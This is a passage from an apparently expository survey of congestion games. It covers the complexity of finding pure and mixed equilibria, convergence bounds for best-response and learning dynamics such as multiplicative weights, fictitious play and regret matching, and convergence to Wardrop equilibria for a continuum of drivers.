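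The order of moves also matters. If A had moved first, from SXYT to SXT, it would have saved 3 and the players would have reached equilibrium in one step. Every link would have carried the same load as in the earlier equilibrium, but A and C would have swapped routes.

### How long the switching can last

If all delays are whole numbers, each switch lowers Φ by at least 1. When delays never fall with load, Φ is at most the sum of the agents' delays, so n agents with delays of at most C each can make at most nC switches. This bound is useful if C is small, but a delay of 10²⁰ takes only 21 digits to write down, so the bound can be exponential in the length of the game's description.

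Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988 for searches of this kind. A PLS problem has a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a value and a set of neighbours. One efficient procedure computes the value of any candidate, and another either finds a neighbour with a lower value or shows that none exists. The task is to find, by any method, a candidate with no lower-value neighbour. In a congestion game the candidates are the profiles, the value is Φ, and two profiles are neighbours if they differ in one agent's route.

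Fabrikant and colleagues proved that finding a pure Nash equilibrium is PLS-complete, which means every problem in PLS can be efficiently converted into it. A fast algorithm for finding pure equilibria would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, including local-search versions of the travelling salesman problem. Nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible, so the hardness result is conditional.

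Their translation for general congestion games starts from a puzzle about variables that take the value 0 or 1. Each clause contains three variables and has a weight w, and an assignment violates the clause if all three have the same value. The task is to find an assignment where flipping any single variable would not reduce the total violated weight. In the corresponding game, each variable is a player and each clause has two resources, a 0-resource and a 1-resource. A player uses either the 0-resources of all the clauses that contain its variable or the 1-resources of all of them. A resource costs nothing when it has one or two users, and costs each user w when it has three. Φ then equals the total violated weight, and a player gains by switching exactly when flipping its variable reduces that weight.

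The result also covers networks in which players have different origins and destinations, and games in which all players choose from the same collection of arbitrary resource sets. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) gave a shorter proof for networks and extended it to undirected links. According to *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, the problem is PLS-complete even with linear costs.

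Fabrikant and colleagues also proved, without any unproved assumption, that some games have starting profiles from which every sequence of improving switches is exponentially long, regardless of the order in which agents move. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that the translations behind such results are "tight", so slow local search in the original problem carries over to the game.

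Ackermann and colleagues gave an example that is easier to follow, in which the players act as a binary counter. Each bit is a group of players, one of whom sets its value by choosing between a 0-resource and a 1-resource. While a higher bit is changing to 1, some of its players leave the 0-resources of the lower bits. This reduces the delays there, so the players who set the lower bits switch back to 0. An n-bit counter needs on the order of n² players and can pass through all 2ⁿ values. With 30 bits, roughly a thousand players can make more than a billion switches, all of them best responses. The example shows only that some order of moves is this slow. But the delays can be set so that every switch at least halves the total delay of the player who moves, so the sequence would be just as long if players ignored small improvements.

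### Settling for an approximate or a mixed equilibrium

It is easy to find a profile where no single switch lowers Φ by more than a small percentage, and the same can be done for every problem in PLS. But such a profile need not be an approximate equilibrium. For example, if Φ is 1,000,000 and one agent could cut its cost from 10 to 1, switching would lower Φ by less than 0.001% but the agent's cost by 90%.

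*Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* (2008) calls a profile an α-approximate equilibrium if no player can cut its cost by a factor of α or more. It proves that finding one is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α above 1. Skopalik and Vöcking's slides for this work, *Inapproximability of Congestion Games*, add that the hardness remains when all delays are positive and increasing. The hard cases need steep or irregular delay functions, and *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* describes them as "rather 'fragile'". With linear delays, the algorithm in *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) finds a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the numbers of players and resources and in 1/ε.

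Finding an equilibrium is no harder when agents can randomise, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. In the clause game it becomes trivial. If every player tosses a fair coin, the three players of a clause are equally likely to meet on either of its resources, so each player's two options have the same expected cost and nobody can gain by deviating.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020), in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games*, proved that finding a mixed equilibrium is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. PPAD is the complexity class that captures the search for fixed points of continuous functions. They showed that the task is equivalent to finding, to exponential precision, a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops.

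This result depends on the precision required. Gradient descent on a bounded smooth function reaches an ε-approximate resting point in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, which is practical for ε = 0.001 but not for ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Babichenko and Rubinstein point out that some algorithms for convex functions run in time polynomial in log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy adds only a modest amount of work. The expected potential of unsplittable agents is not convex, and their theorem makes it unlikely that any algorithm runs this fast for all congestion games.

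### Games in which equilibrium is within reach

Fabrikant and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a pure equilibrium in polynomial time when all players share one origin and one destination. It replaces each link with n parallel copies that can carry one unit each and have costs d(1), d(2), …, d(n), where d is the link's delay function. Delays never fall as load rises, so a minimum-cost flow fills the copies in order, and its cost is the lowest possible Φ. Fast algorithms exist for computing a minimum-cost flow in whole units. In the three-player network, the link from S to X becomes three links with costs 2, 3 and 5, and the minimum-cost flow of three units has a cost of 15, the value that A and C reached by switching.

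Players who switch one at a time may still take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium in these games, even when one is easy to compute centrally. Ackermann and colleagues start from a slow game whose players have different origins and destinations. They add a common origin with a link to each old origin, and a common destination with a link from each old destination. Each new link has no delay for one user and a prohibitively long delay for two. If every player begins on its own pair of new links, nobody ever moves to another pair, and the players repeat the slow sequence of the original game.

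Their result for matroids does bound the players' own moves. A player's strategies are the bases of a matroid if they all have the same number of resources, called the rank, and satisfy an exchange rule: for any two strategies X and Y, each resource that is only in X can be replaced by one that is only in Y to give another valid strategy. Choosing one of several parallel links is the simplest case, with rank 1. Choosing any five servers from a list has rank 5. If every player has a strategy set of this kind, n players with m resources and rank at most r reach a pure equilibrium after at most

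n² · m · r

best responses. For 100 drivers on 10 parallel links that is 100,000, however large the delays are.

The proof replaces each delay with its position in a sorted list of all possible delays, of which there are at most nm. In a matroid, a best response breaks down into one-for-one swaps, none of which moves to a slower resource and at least one of which moves to a faster one. With positions in place of delays, the sum that defines Φ therefore falls by at least 1 with each best response. The sum has at most nr terms of at most nm each, which gives the bound. The argument applies only to best responses, but it works even for delays that decrease as load increases.

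Routes through a network usually break the exchange rule. In the three-player network, going from SXT to SXYT replaces one link with two. Ackermann and colleagues proved that any strategy set that is not a matroid contains such a one-for-two trade, once they discard strategies that merely add resources to another strategy. These trades are enough to build the binary counter if the game's designer can choose the delays and which resources the players share. No condition on each player's own options that is weaker than the matroid property can therefore rule out exponentially long sequences.

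Chien and Sinclair, in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, allow arbitrary strategy sets as long as all players have the same one. They also require bounded jumps, which means that one more user never multiplies a resource's delay by more than a factor α:

d(t + 1) ≤ α · d(t) for every t ≥ 1.

A delay proportional to load satisfies this with α = 2. Players switch only if they save more than a fraction ε of their current cost, and the player with the largest fractional saving goes first. The switching then ends within

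⌈(nα/ε) · log(nC)⌉

steps, where C is the most any player can pay. For 100 players with α = 2, ε = 0.1 and C = 1,000,000, the bound is about 37,000.

The reason is that any player could copy the mover's new strategy at a cost of at most α times the mover's new cost. If another player's cost before the switch were more than α times the mover's, that player would have had a larger fractional saving and would have moved first. The mover's cost before the switch is therefore at least Φ/(αn), and each switch lowers Φ by more than a fraction ε/(αn). A similar bound holds for any order of moves in which every player regularly gets a turn.

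Finding an exact equilibrium in these games is still PLS-complete, even with α = 2. It also matters that the agents have the same options. *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* describes games with bounded jumps but different strategy sets in which, from certain starting profiles, every sequence of moves to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long.

### Agents of different sizes

The finite improvement property can fail if agents differ in size. Suppose one agent of size 1 and another of size 2 join a link whose delay is c(load), and each agent's cost is its size times the delay. If the game has an exact potential, the costs they face on joining must add up to the same total in either order. The total is c(1) + 2c(3) if the small agent joins first and 2c(2) + c(3) if the large one does, and these are equal only if c(3) − c(2) = c(2) − c(1). With c(x) = x both totals are 7, but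 with c(x) = x² they are 19 and 17.

Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2011) proved in *Characterizing the Existence of Potential Functions in Weighted Congestion Games* that every game with agents of unequal sizes and costs from a given set of functions has an exact potential if and only if all the functions in the set are affine. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2005) had already shown in *Selfish unsplittable flows* that a pure equilibrium always exists with linear delays, but may not exist with other delays, even with two players.

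A small game illustrates the failure. Resources P₁ and P₂ have delay 2x² at load x, and Q₁ and Q₂ have delay 9x. An agent of size 1 chooses between {P₁, Q₁} and {P₂, Q₂}, and an agent of size 2 chooses between {P₁, Q₂} and {P₂, Q₁}. The two agents always share exactly one resource.

| | Delay if they share a P | Delay if they share a Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of size 1 | 18 + 9 = 27 | 27 + 2 = 29 |
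| Agent of size 2 | 18 + 18 = 36 | 27 + 8 = 35 |

The small agent prefers to share a P and the large one prefers to share a Q. Either can change which type they share by switching alone, so one of them always wants to move, and they cycle through the four profiles forever. *On the Existence of Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* shows that, for two players, a set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium exactly when all of them are monotonic and any two non-constant ones satisfy c₁(x) = a·c₂(x) + b for some constants a and b. The functions 2x² and 9x do not meet the second condition. *On the Complexity of Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Congestion and Local-Effect Games* proves that, in network games with agents of unequal size, it is strongly NP-hard to determine whether a pure equilibrium exists.

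The loss is smaller if agents ignore modest savings. In the example, no switch saves more than 7%. *Approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* uses approximate potential functions to show that switching ends if agents move only when doing so cuts their cost by more than a certain factor, which is at most 4/3 for quadratic costs and 3/2 for concave costs.

### The same problems with divisible traffic

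Suppose a continuum of drivers of total size 1 replaces each player in the clause game, and each resource's delay is zero up to a load of 2 and rises continuously after that. If half of each group uses the 0-resources and half uses the 1-resources, every load is 1.5 and nobody has any delay. This split is a Wardrop equilibrium, and finding it requires no search.

Divisible traffic makes equilibria easier to compute in every network where all drivers have the same delay functions. With several origins and destinations, the parallel-copies construction leads to a minimum-cost flow problem whose best solution may send half a unit along a path, which is possible for a continuum of drivers but not for whole agents. Fabrikant and colleagues use this construction to compute approximate Wardrop equilibria. Suppose total demand is 1 and there are m links whose delays have slope at most K. They cut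 each link into slices of capacity ε/(4mK) and set the cost of each slice to its average delay. The minimum-cost flow is then the solution to a linear programme. In that flow, any path that carries at least ε of the traffic is at most ε slower than the fastest alternative, and the computation takes time polynomial in m, K and 1/ε. General methods for convex programmes, such as the ellipsoid method, can also minimise the Beckmann potential directly.

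This advantage disappears if groups of drivers have different delay functions for the same link, because they no longer share a potential. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* proves that finding a Wardrop equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, even with affine delays. The same is true for large players who split their traffic across routes and have different delay functions.

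## Indivisible agents that learn at the same time

Agents who take turns switching to better routes always reach a pure equilibrium, because each switch lowers the potential. Learning agents usually choose at the same time, using past costs and without knowing what the others will choose. Low regret is not enough to make them settle. They do settle under some learning rules, but a few of these rules can take an extremely large number of rounds.

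### Zero regret without settling

Suppose the two unsplittable players on links A and B repeat the four-round cycle described earlier. The table compares each player's delay with the delay it would have had on either link, given the other player's choice.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Each pays | Player 1 on A / on B | Player 2 on A / on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 2 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
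| 2 | A | B | 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| 3 | B | B | 2 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| 4 | B | A | 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Total | | | 6 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |

Because the totals are equal, both players have zero regret, so the distribution of their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though they share a link in half of the rounds. The distribution also passes a stricter test, because each of the four combinations occurs equally often, as it would if both players tossed fair coins. Their play differs from coin-tossing only in its order, since player 1 always takes the link that player 2 used last, and player 2 always takes the link that player 1 did not use last. If player 1 stayed on A and player 2 kept to its habit, they would soon stop sharing a link. Regret does not reflect this, because it depends only on how often each combination occurs.

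A learning rule with a no-regret guarantee can produce this cycle. Under one such rule, each player follows the four-round script as long as the other does, and switches permanently to MWU with a shrinking step size if the other departs from it. Regret under the script never exceeds a small constant, and regret under MWU grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the rule has no regret against any opponent.

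Anagnostides and colleagues point out that if the strategies of no-regret learners converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. The cost of every path then converges too, so if an agent's limiting strategy cost more than some path, its regret would grow by nearly the same amount in every round, which no-regret learning rules out.

Players can also have no regret while using only strictly dominated options. Suppose each player gets two more options, A and B with a toll of 0.05 each. These are strictly dominated, because the same links are available without the toll. Now suppose the players always choose toll options, with player 1 on A and player 2 on B in odd rounds and the reverse in even rounds. They never share a link, so each has a cost of 1.05 per round. Always taking A without the toll would have cost 1.5 on average, because the other player is on A half the time. Both players therefore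 have negative regret. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs no-regret algorithms that converge to coarse correlated equilibria of this kind.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) show in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that, when minimising a single convex function, vanishing regret brings the function's average value down to the minimum. (They maximise, so their condition is concavity.) Without convexity this can fail, even in one dimension. They give a polynomial whose slopes at 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 are 2, −1, −2 and 1. An algorithm that cycles through these points has zero regret with respect to the slopes it observes, because the slopes sum to zero and so do the products of each slope with its point. But the slope is at least 1 in size at each of these points, so none is close to a resting point.

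### Why multiplicative weights leave the coin-tossing equilibrium

Multiplicative weights update (MWU) behaves better than no-regret learning in general. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* that agents who use MWU with small steps reach a pure Nash equilibrium in almost all congestion games. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, describe this as a result about randomised versions of MWU, which converge with high probability if the learning rate is small enough.

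The running example shows why mixed equilibria do not last. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 take A, and suppose that they update with exact expected costs. Under MWU the logarithm of player 1's odds on A changes by −η(2q − 1) each round, and player 2's by −η(2p − 1). Near the coin-tossing equilibrium, this has two effects:

- the sum of the players' deviations from ½ shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η/2 per round;
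- the difference between their deviations grows by a factor of about 1 + η/2 per round.

If both players favour A, each finds A more congested and chooses it less often. If player 1 favours A and player 2 favours B, each finds its preferred link slightly less congested and chooses it more often. With η = 0.1 and a start at p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, after about 110 rounds player 1 takes A and player 2 takes B, each with probability 0.99. The players reach the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is a saddle of the expected potential, only if they start with p exactly equal to q.

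Kleinberg and colleagues called a mixed equilibrium weakly stable if fixing any one player on a path it might use leaves all the others indifferent among the paths they might use. If two players each toss a coin to choose between links A and B, their equilibrium is not weakly stable, because a player who knows that the other is on A strictly prefers B. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that MWU approaches the set of weakly stable equilibria in every congestion game, and that if the costs are drawn at random, these equilibria are all pure with probability 1. Exceptions require coincidences in the costs, such as links with equal constant delays, where every mixture is an equilibrium.

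Some pure equilibria are unstable too. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that the pure equilibria used to prove standard worst-case bounds on efficiency are strict saddles of the expected potential, and that natural learning dynamics reach them only from a set of starting points with measure zero. These equilibria depend on exact indifference, like the bad equilibrium in the three-player game discussed earlier.

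### Two versions of MWU and the effect of large steps

MWU has two versions that textbooks often treat as interchangeable. For a learning rate ε between 0 and 1, the linear version multiplies the probability of a path with expected cost c by 1 − εc, and the exponential version multiplies it by (1 − ε)ᶜ. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The exponential version is the rule defined earlier, with η = −ln(1 − ε). When ε is small, the two factors are almost equal.

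Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that, in every congestion game, the linear version lowers the expected potential in every round where the probabilities change. Each agent may have its own constant learning rate εᵢ, as long as 1 − εᵢc is positive for every cost c the agent might face. The rates need not be small.

Their proof uses an inequality that Baum and Eagon published in the 1960s. Take a polynomial in several sets of probabilities, with no negative coefficients. Multiply each probability by the polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, and rescale each set to sum to one. The polynomial's value then rises, unless nothing changes. Palaiopanos and colleagues wrote a constant minus the expected potential as a polynomial of this kind, arranged so that its derivative with respect to agent i's probability of a path with expected cost c is 1/εᵢ − c. Baum and Eagon's step then becomes

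new probability = old probability × (1/εᵢ − c) / (1/εᵢ − average cost),

which is exactly linear MWU. If the points where the rule stops are isolated and every path starts with positive probability, the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

The exponential version has no such guarantee when its steps are large. In the simplest counterexample, two agents choose between links A and B, each with a delay equal to half its load, and ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, so η = 10. If both agents start by taking A with probability 0.9, A has the higher expected delay, so both lower their probability of taking it to 0.14. B then has the higher expected delay, so both raise their probability of taking A to 0.86. This probability ends up alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855, and the agents share a link about three quarters of the time, compared with half if each chose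 by tossing a coin. Linear MWU with the same ε takes both agents from 0.9 almost exactly to ½ in one round.

A second example produces chaos. One link's delay is a quarter of its load, the other's is 1.4 times as large at the same load, and η is 40. Palaiopanos and colleagues found a starting probability to which both agents return after exactly three rounds. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that there are cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and separate again.

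Both examples require the two agents to start with identical probabilities, because the exponential rule widens any difference between them. In the first example, the gap between the two agents' log-odds on A grows by 10(p − q) each round, and in the second by 24(p − q). This continues until the agents are on different links, which is a pure equilibrium. The examples do refute the claim that exponential MWU always converges in congestion games, but a small difference between these two agents' starting probabilities would end the cycles and the chaos. Overshooting of this kind is a more serious problem for a continuum of drivers.

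Taking turns also prevents overshooting. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that agents who update one after another with any FTRL rule never make the potential worse, whatever the learning rate. In the first example, player 1 would drop from 0.9 to 0.14, and player 2 would then rise from 0.9 to 0.997 because A is mostly free. When all agents update together, the same result holds for learning rates up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the gradient of the potential can change. However, FTRL with such small steps can still take a very long time to reach an equilibrium.

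### How accumulated history delays the next useful move

The slow games are based on a construction that Panageas, Patris, Skoulakis and Cevher published in 2023. Player 1 picks a row of a table, player 2 picks a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell. With four strategies each, the table is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
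| Row 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The shared payoff is a potential, though here the players want it to be high. From the cell worth 1, player 1 can raise the payoff to 2 by moving to row 4. Player 2 can then raise it to 3 by moving to column 4, and so on along a path that spirals in to the 7. At each step exactly one player can gain by switching, and the gain is always 1. Players who switch to their best reply therefore reach the 7 in six moves.

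In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the whole history of play. If play starts at the cell worth 1 and players stay where they are when two strategies are tied, it follows the same path but stays longer at each step.

| Current payoff | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent there | 1 | 2 | 7 | 28 | 141 | 846 |

At the cell worth 6, for example, player 2 could get 7 by switching to column 3. But column 3 would have earned nothing in any earlier round, while column 2 has a total of 845 by then. Each further round adds 7 to column 3's total and 6 to column 2's, so column 3 catches up by 1 per round and player 2 switches only after 846 rounds. In a larger game, column 3 would be the current strategy at the next step, and the totals built up during this wait would make the following waits longer still. The waiting time is multiplied by about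 4, then 5, then 6, and so on. Fictitious play needs 1,025 rounds to reach the best cell in this game, and about 4.7 million in the version with six strategies per player.

MWU has the same problem. In the earlier example, it needed a thousand rounds to make up for a thousand rounds of history. Changing a constant η does not shorten this wait, because it scales the log-odds deficit and the rate of catching up equally.

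Extending the argument to all of FTRL was harder because FTRL tends to mix strategies, especially when the step size is small. If it started from equal probabilities on this table, it would find the best cell within a constant number of rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add a row and a column with large negative payoffs, which make every strategy except the first look bad after one round and force play to the start of the spiral. They divide the play that follows into periods. During each period, nearly all the probability is on one cell of the path or on the move to the next. Play cannot skip a period, because once a player starts to switch, the switch finishes before the other player can react. The other player's next strategy has a deficit that grows in proportion to the time elapsed, and this delays the reaction.

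With m strategies per player, the result is at least

2^Ω(m log m)

rounds before play comes within an inverse polynomial of a Nash equilibrium, where Ω(m log m) means at least a constant times m log m. The bound holds for every regularizer that treats all strategies alike, for constant step sizes, and for step sizes that shrink like 1/t^α with α below 1. It also holds if the players take turns.

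The same paper proves an upper bound that depends on the same mechanism. It assumes that players take turns and are lazy, meaning that they change strategy only if the new one would improve their current payoff by at least ε. Any no-regret rule then reaches a 2ε-equilibrium within exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds. Each change raises the potential by at least ε, so there are at most (range of the potential)/ε changes. The wait between changes is at most a constant over ε times the number of rounds already played, since by then recent experience outweighs the older history. Laziness therefore rules out endless cycles like the one on links A and B, but at ε = 0.1 the bound's exponent is on the order of 100.

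Projected gradient descent avoids these delays because it keeps only the current strategy from one round to the next, and no probability can fall below zero. A player who has spent a million rounds on row 4 can leave it as quickly as one who has just arrived. If row 2's payoff is 1 higher, each step moves η/2 of probability from row 4 to row 2, and the whole move takes about 2/η rounds. In general, if η is small enough, each step improves the potential by at least a constant multiple of the squared distance moved. The potential is bounded, so some step within order 1/ε² rounds must be shorter than ε, and a short step of gradient descent means that play is close to equilibrium. With a small η, the steps of FTRL must also become short, but, as noted earlier, short FTRL steps are poor evidence that play is near equilibrium.

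Fictitious play can be even slower with more players. Let n players have two strategies each, so that the strategy profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube and a switch by one player moves along an edge. A "snake" is a path along the edges that never comes next to a corner it visited earlier, apart from the one it has just left. Anagnostides and colleagues give every player a payoff equal to the position along the snake, and zero elsewhere. At each corner before the last, only one player can gain by switching, and the wait at the k-th corner is at least (k − 1)! rounds. Snakes can visit a constant fraction of the 2ⁿ corners, so the total is doubly exponential in n:

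2^Ω(2ⁿ).

With five players, the longest snake visits 14 of the 32 corners, and the wait at the 13th is at least 12! rounds, or about 479 million. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gain the player is missing shrinks to about 1/2ⁿ, so for large n the bound applies to fairly precise equilibria. Whether FTRL with small steps can be this slow is an open question.

### Regret matching with and without old debts

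Regret matching, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, has no step size. An agent keeps a running total for each path, and in each round adds the amount it would have saved by taking that path:

r(p) ← r(p) + (agent's expected cost) − ℓ(p).

It then chooses each path with probability proportional to r(p), counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, it keeps its previous strategy. Regret matching+ (RM+), which Tammelin introduced in 2014, differs only in resetting negative totals to zero after every round. Superhuman poker programs have used RM+.

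The reset matters when costs change. In the earlier example, A costs 2 and B costs 1 for a thousand rounds, the agent uses B throughout, and then the costs swap. Under regret matching, the total for A is −1,000 at the swap and the total for B is 0, so the agent stays on B for another thousand rounds while the total for A rises back to 0. Under RM+, the reset has kept the total for A at 0, so it becomes positive after one round and the agent switches to A.

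In the spiral games, the delay for regret matching grows at every step. Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) prove that regret matching can need m^Ω(m) rounds to come within an inverse polynomial of a Nash equilibrium, even with two players who share the same payoff. Taking turns or starting from equal probabilities does not help. The same agents come within ε of the set of coarse correlated equilibria in order 1/ε² rounds, but take exp(Ω(1/ε)) rounds to come within ε of a Nash equilibrium.

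By contrast, RM+ needs only order 1/ε⁴ rounds in potential games when agents take turns. For agents who also skip the update when they could gain at most ε, the bound is

1 + (m · Φ_range)² / ε⁴

rounds, where m is the largest number of strategies any player has and Φ_range is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential. Each update by an agent that could gain more than ε improves the potential by at least ε² divided by the sum of that agent's totals. That sum is at most m√t after t rounds, because RM+ is a no-regret rule. The improvements therefore shrink slowly enough to use up the whole range of the potential in polynomial time. Low regret, which guarantees nothing about Nash equilibrium on its own, here determines how fast the agents approach one.

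In *Self-Bounding Regret Matching+ in Potential Games and Product-Simplex Optimization* (August 2026), Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana reduced the number of rounds to order 1/ε². They proved that an update can lengthen an agent's vector of totals by at most √(m − 1) times the amount it improves the potential. The potential can improve only by its range, so the totals stay below a fixed bound however long the agents play. For m = 4, a range of 1 and ε = 0.1, the earlier formula gives about 160,000 rounds. Using the new bound in the same argument gives about 350 if all the totals start at zero. For agents who update at every turn, the order is still 1/ε², but the constant depends on the path of play.

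Less is known about RM+ when all agents update at once. The 2025 paper proves a bound of order 1/ε⁴ if the totals start above a certain threshold, and of order 1/ε⁸ if they start at zero. The improvement to 1/ε² extends to simultaneous play only in symmetric games where all agents start alike. For example, if two players choose between links A and B and both start on A, they both switch to B in the second round, and from the third round on they choose each link with probability 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, but also the saddle point that MWU moves away from when the players differ slightly.

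If agents who take turns multiply all their RM+ totals by a constant slightly below 1 in each round, old regrets fade, so the agents also need only on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

### From payoff tables to road networks

The lower bounds concern potential games written as tables of payoffs. Whether they apply to traffic depends on how such a table can be turned into a network. Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, cites a theorem from *Representation of Finite Games as Network Congestion Games*. By this theorem, a finite game can be written as a network congestion game with equal weights and costs that never fall with load if and only if it has an exact potential. But Milchtaich's definition of a network congestion game allows edges that are closed to some players and costs that are negative, both of which are unusual on real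 roads.

The spiral games do not need negative delays. The table can be drawn as a grid of streets in which player 1 must drive along one row and player 2 along one column, so their routes share exactly one crossing. A crossing causes no delay if one player uses it, and delays each player by 7 minus the payoff in that cell if both do. Each player's total delay is then 7 minus their payoff, so their incentives are the same as in the table. All delays are non-negative and never fall with load. Adding a delay of 1 to every crossing would not change any incentive, since each route has the same number of crossings. The construction works for any two-player game with a shared payoff, including the one with the extra row and column that slows down FTRL.

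Closing the streets between crossings in each row to player 2, and those in each column to player 1, stops drivers from turning at a crossing. The network then reproduces the payoff table exactly, so the two-player bounds for FTRL and regret matching hold on it.

If every street is open, one-way streets and fixed delays can have almost the same effect. Traffic runs only rightwards and downwards. Player 1's entrance to row i has a delay of (m − i)D and its exit a delay of iD, and player 2's columns follow the same pattern. Every straight route then has a fixed delay of mD. A driver who turns ends up in a later row or column and has a fixed delay at least D longer. If D is larger than any delay at a crossing, turning is never a best reply to a player who drives straight. Fictitious play and regret matching, started on straight routes, therefore never use routes with turns and are as slow as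 before. FTRL that starts with equal probabilities puts some weight on those routes in the first round, so its lower bound would need a new proof.

The doubly exponential bound for fictitious play also holds for congestion games with non-negative delays. In the construction, each of the 2ⁿ profiles has its own resource, which a player uses whenever its strategy matches that profile, and which causes a delay only when all n players use it. Because the game has R = 2ⁿ resources, the bound is doubly exponential in the number of players n but only exponential in R log R, much like the two-player bound in terms of m.

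These networks are congestion games, but they have a separate, carefully chosen delay for each meeting of two routes, and the players have no routes in common. The spiral cannot occur on parallel links. With two players, the delay on a link depends only on whether the other player also uses it, so each row of the table can have at most two different values, but row 2 of the spiral has three.

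## Proving convergence for a continuum of drivers

On any network, if the regret of a continuum of drivers vanishes, their average flow and the flow on most days approach a Wardrop equilibrium, whichever learning rules they use. Constructions like the spiral therefore cannot keep them away from equilibrium. The proof takes a few lines, and only one of them fails for indivisible agents.

### From regret to equilibrium

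Let fᵗ be the flow on day t, f\* a Wardrop equilibrium, and ℓₚ(fᵗ) the travel time on path p that day. The Beckmann potential B is convex, so it never dips below its tangent at fᵗ, and its derivative with respect to the flow on path p is ℓₚ(fᵗ). Therefore

B(fᵗ) − B(f\*) ≤ Σₚ ℓₚ(fᵗ) fᵗₚ − Σₚ ℓₚ(fᵗ) f\*ₚ.

The right-hand side is the total travel time on day t minus the total that the equilibrium flow would have at day t's travel times.

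Now average over T days. The equilibrium flow is a fixed division of the drivers among paths, so at the travel times of those days it cannot do better than putting everyone on the path with the lowest average travel time. The average of the right-hand side is therefore at most r, the drivers' total regret per day:

average over days of [B(fᵗ) − B(f\*)] ≤ r.

With several origins and destinations, the same comparison holds for each pair, and r is the sum of their regrets.

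Convexity also implies that B at the average flow is at most the average of B over the days, so the average flow approaches the set of equilibria if r tends to zero. Because no day's gap is negative, an average gap of at most r means that at most a share r/g of the days can have a gap above g. With r = 0.01, for example, at most one day in ten has a gap above 0.1.

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* gives the proof in this form and notes that the result for the average flow holds in any game with a convex potential. It also shows that randomising makes no difference with a continuum of drivers. If drivers choose their paths at random and independently, the share on each path equals its expected value with probability 1, so the flow is the same as if the traffic were divided in those proportions.

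In the earlier example, where all drivers take link A on odd days and link B on even days, the potential is 2 every day, 1 above its minimum. The drivers' total travel time is 4 a day. At the same link travel times, the equilibrium flow would have totaled 2, so the bound allows a gap of up to 2. The drivers can stay away from equilibrium only because they have regret every day.

### The line that fails for indivisible agents

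For two unsplittable players, the expected potential replaces B. Its gradient still gives each player's incentives, and the average of the right-hand side is still at most the players' total regret. But the expected potential is not convex, so the first inequality can fail.

The four-round cycle with zero regret shows where this happens. Let f\* be the equilibrium with player 1 on A and player 2 on B. The right-hand side is then the players' total travel time in a round, minus the sum of the times each would have had on its equilibrium link with the other player's choice unchanged.

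| Round | Player 1, player 2 | Potential above its minimum | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | B, B | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 4 | B, A | 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Total | | 2 | 0 |

The inequality holds in the first three rounds but fails in round 4. The players are then at the other equilibrium, where each would lose by moving alone to its link in f\*, so the right-hand side is −2 even though the potential is at its minimum. The −2 cancels the positive terms from the rounds in which the players shared a link, so the average gap can be positive even when regret is zero.

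### How steep costs affect the guarantee

Drivers can be far from satisfied even when the potential gap is small. Blum and colleagues, who first published their convergence theorem in 2006, illustrate this with two links and a total demand of 1. One link's delay jumps from 0 to 1 when its load exceeds ⅓, and the other's does so when its load exceeds ⅔. Suppose the load on the first link alternates daily between slightly more and slightly less than ⅓. Each link then has a delay of 1 on half of the days, so the drivers have almost no regret. The loads are nearly at equilibrium and the potential is nearly at its minimum. Yet every day at least a third of the drivers have a delay of 1 while the other link has no delay.

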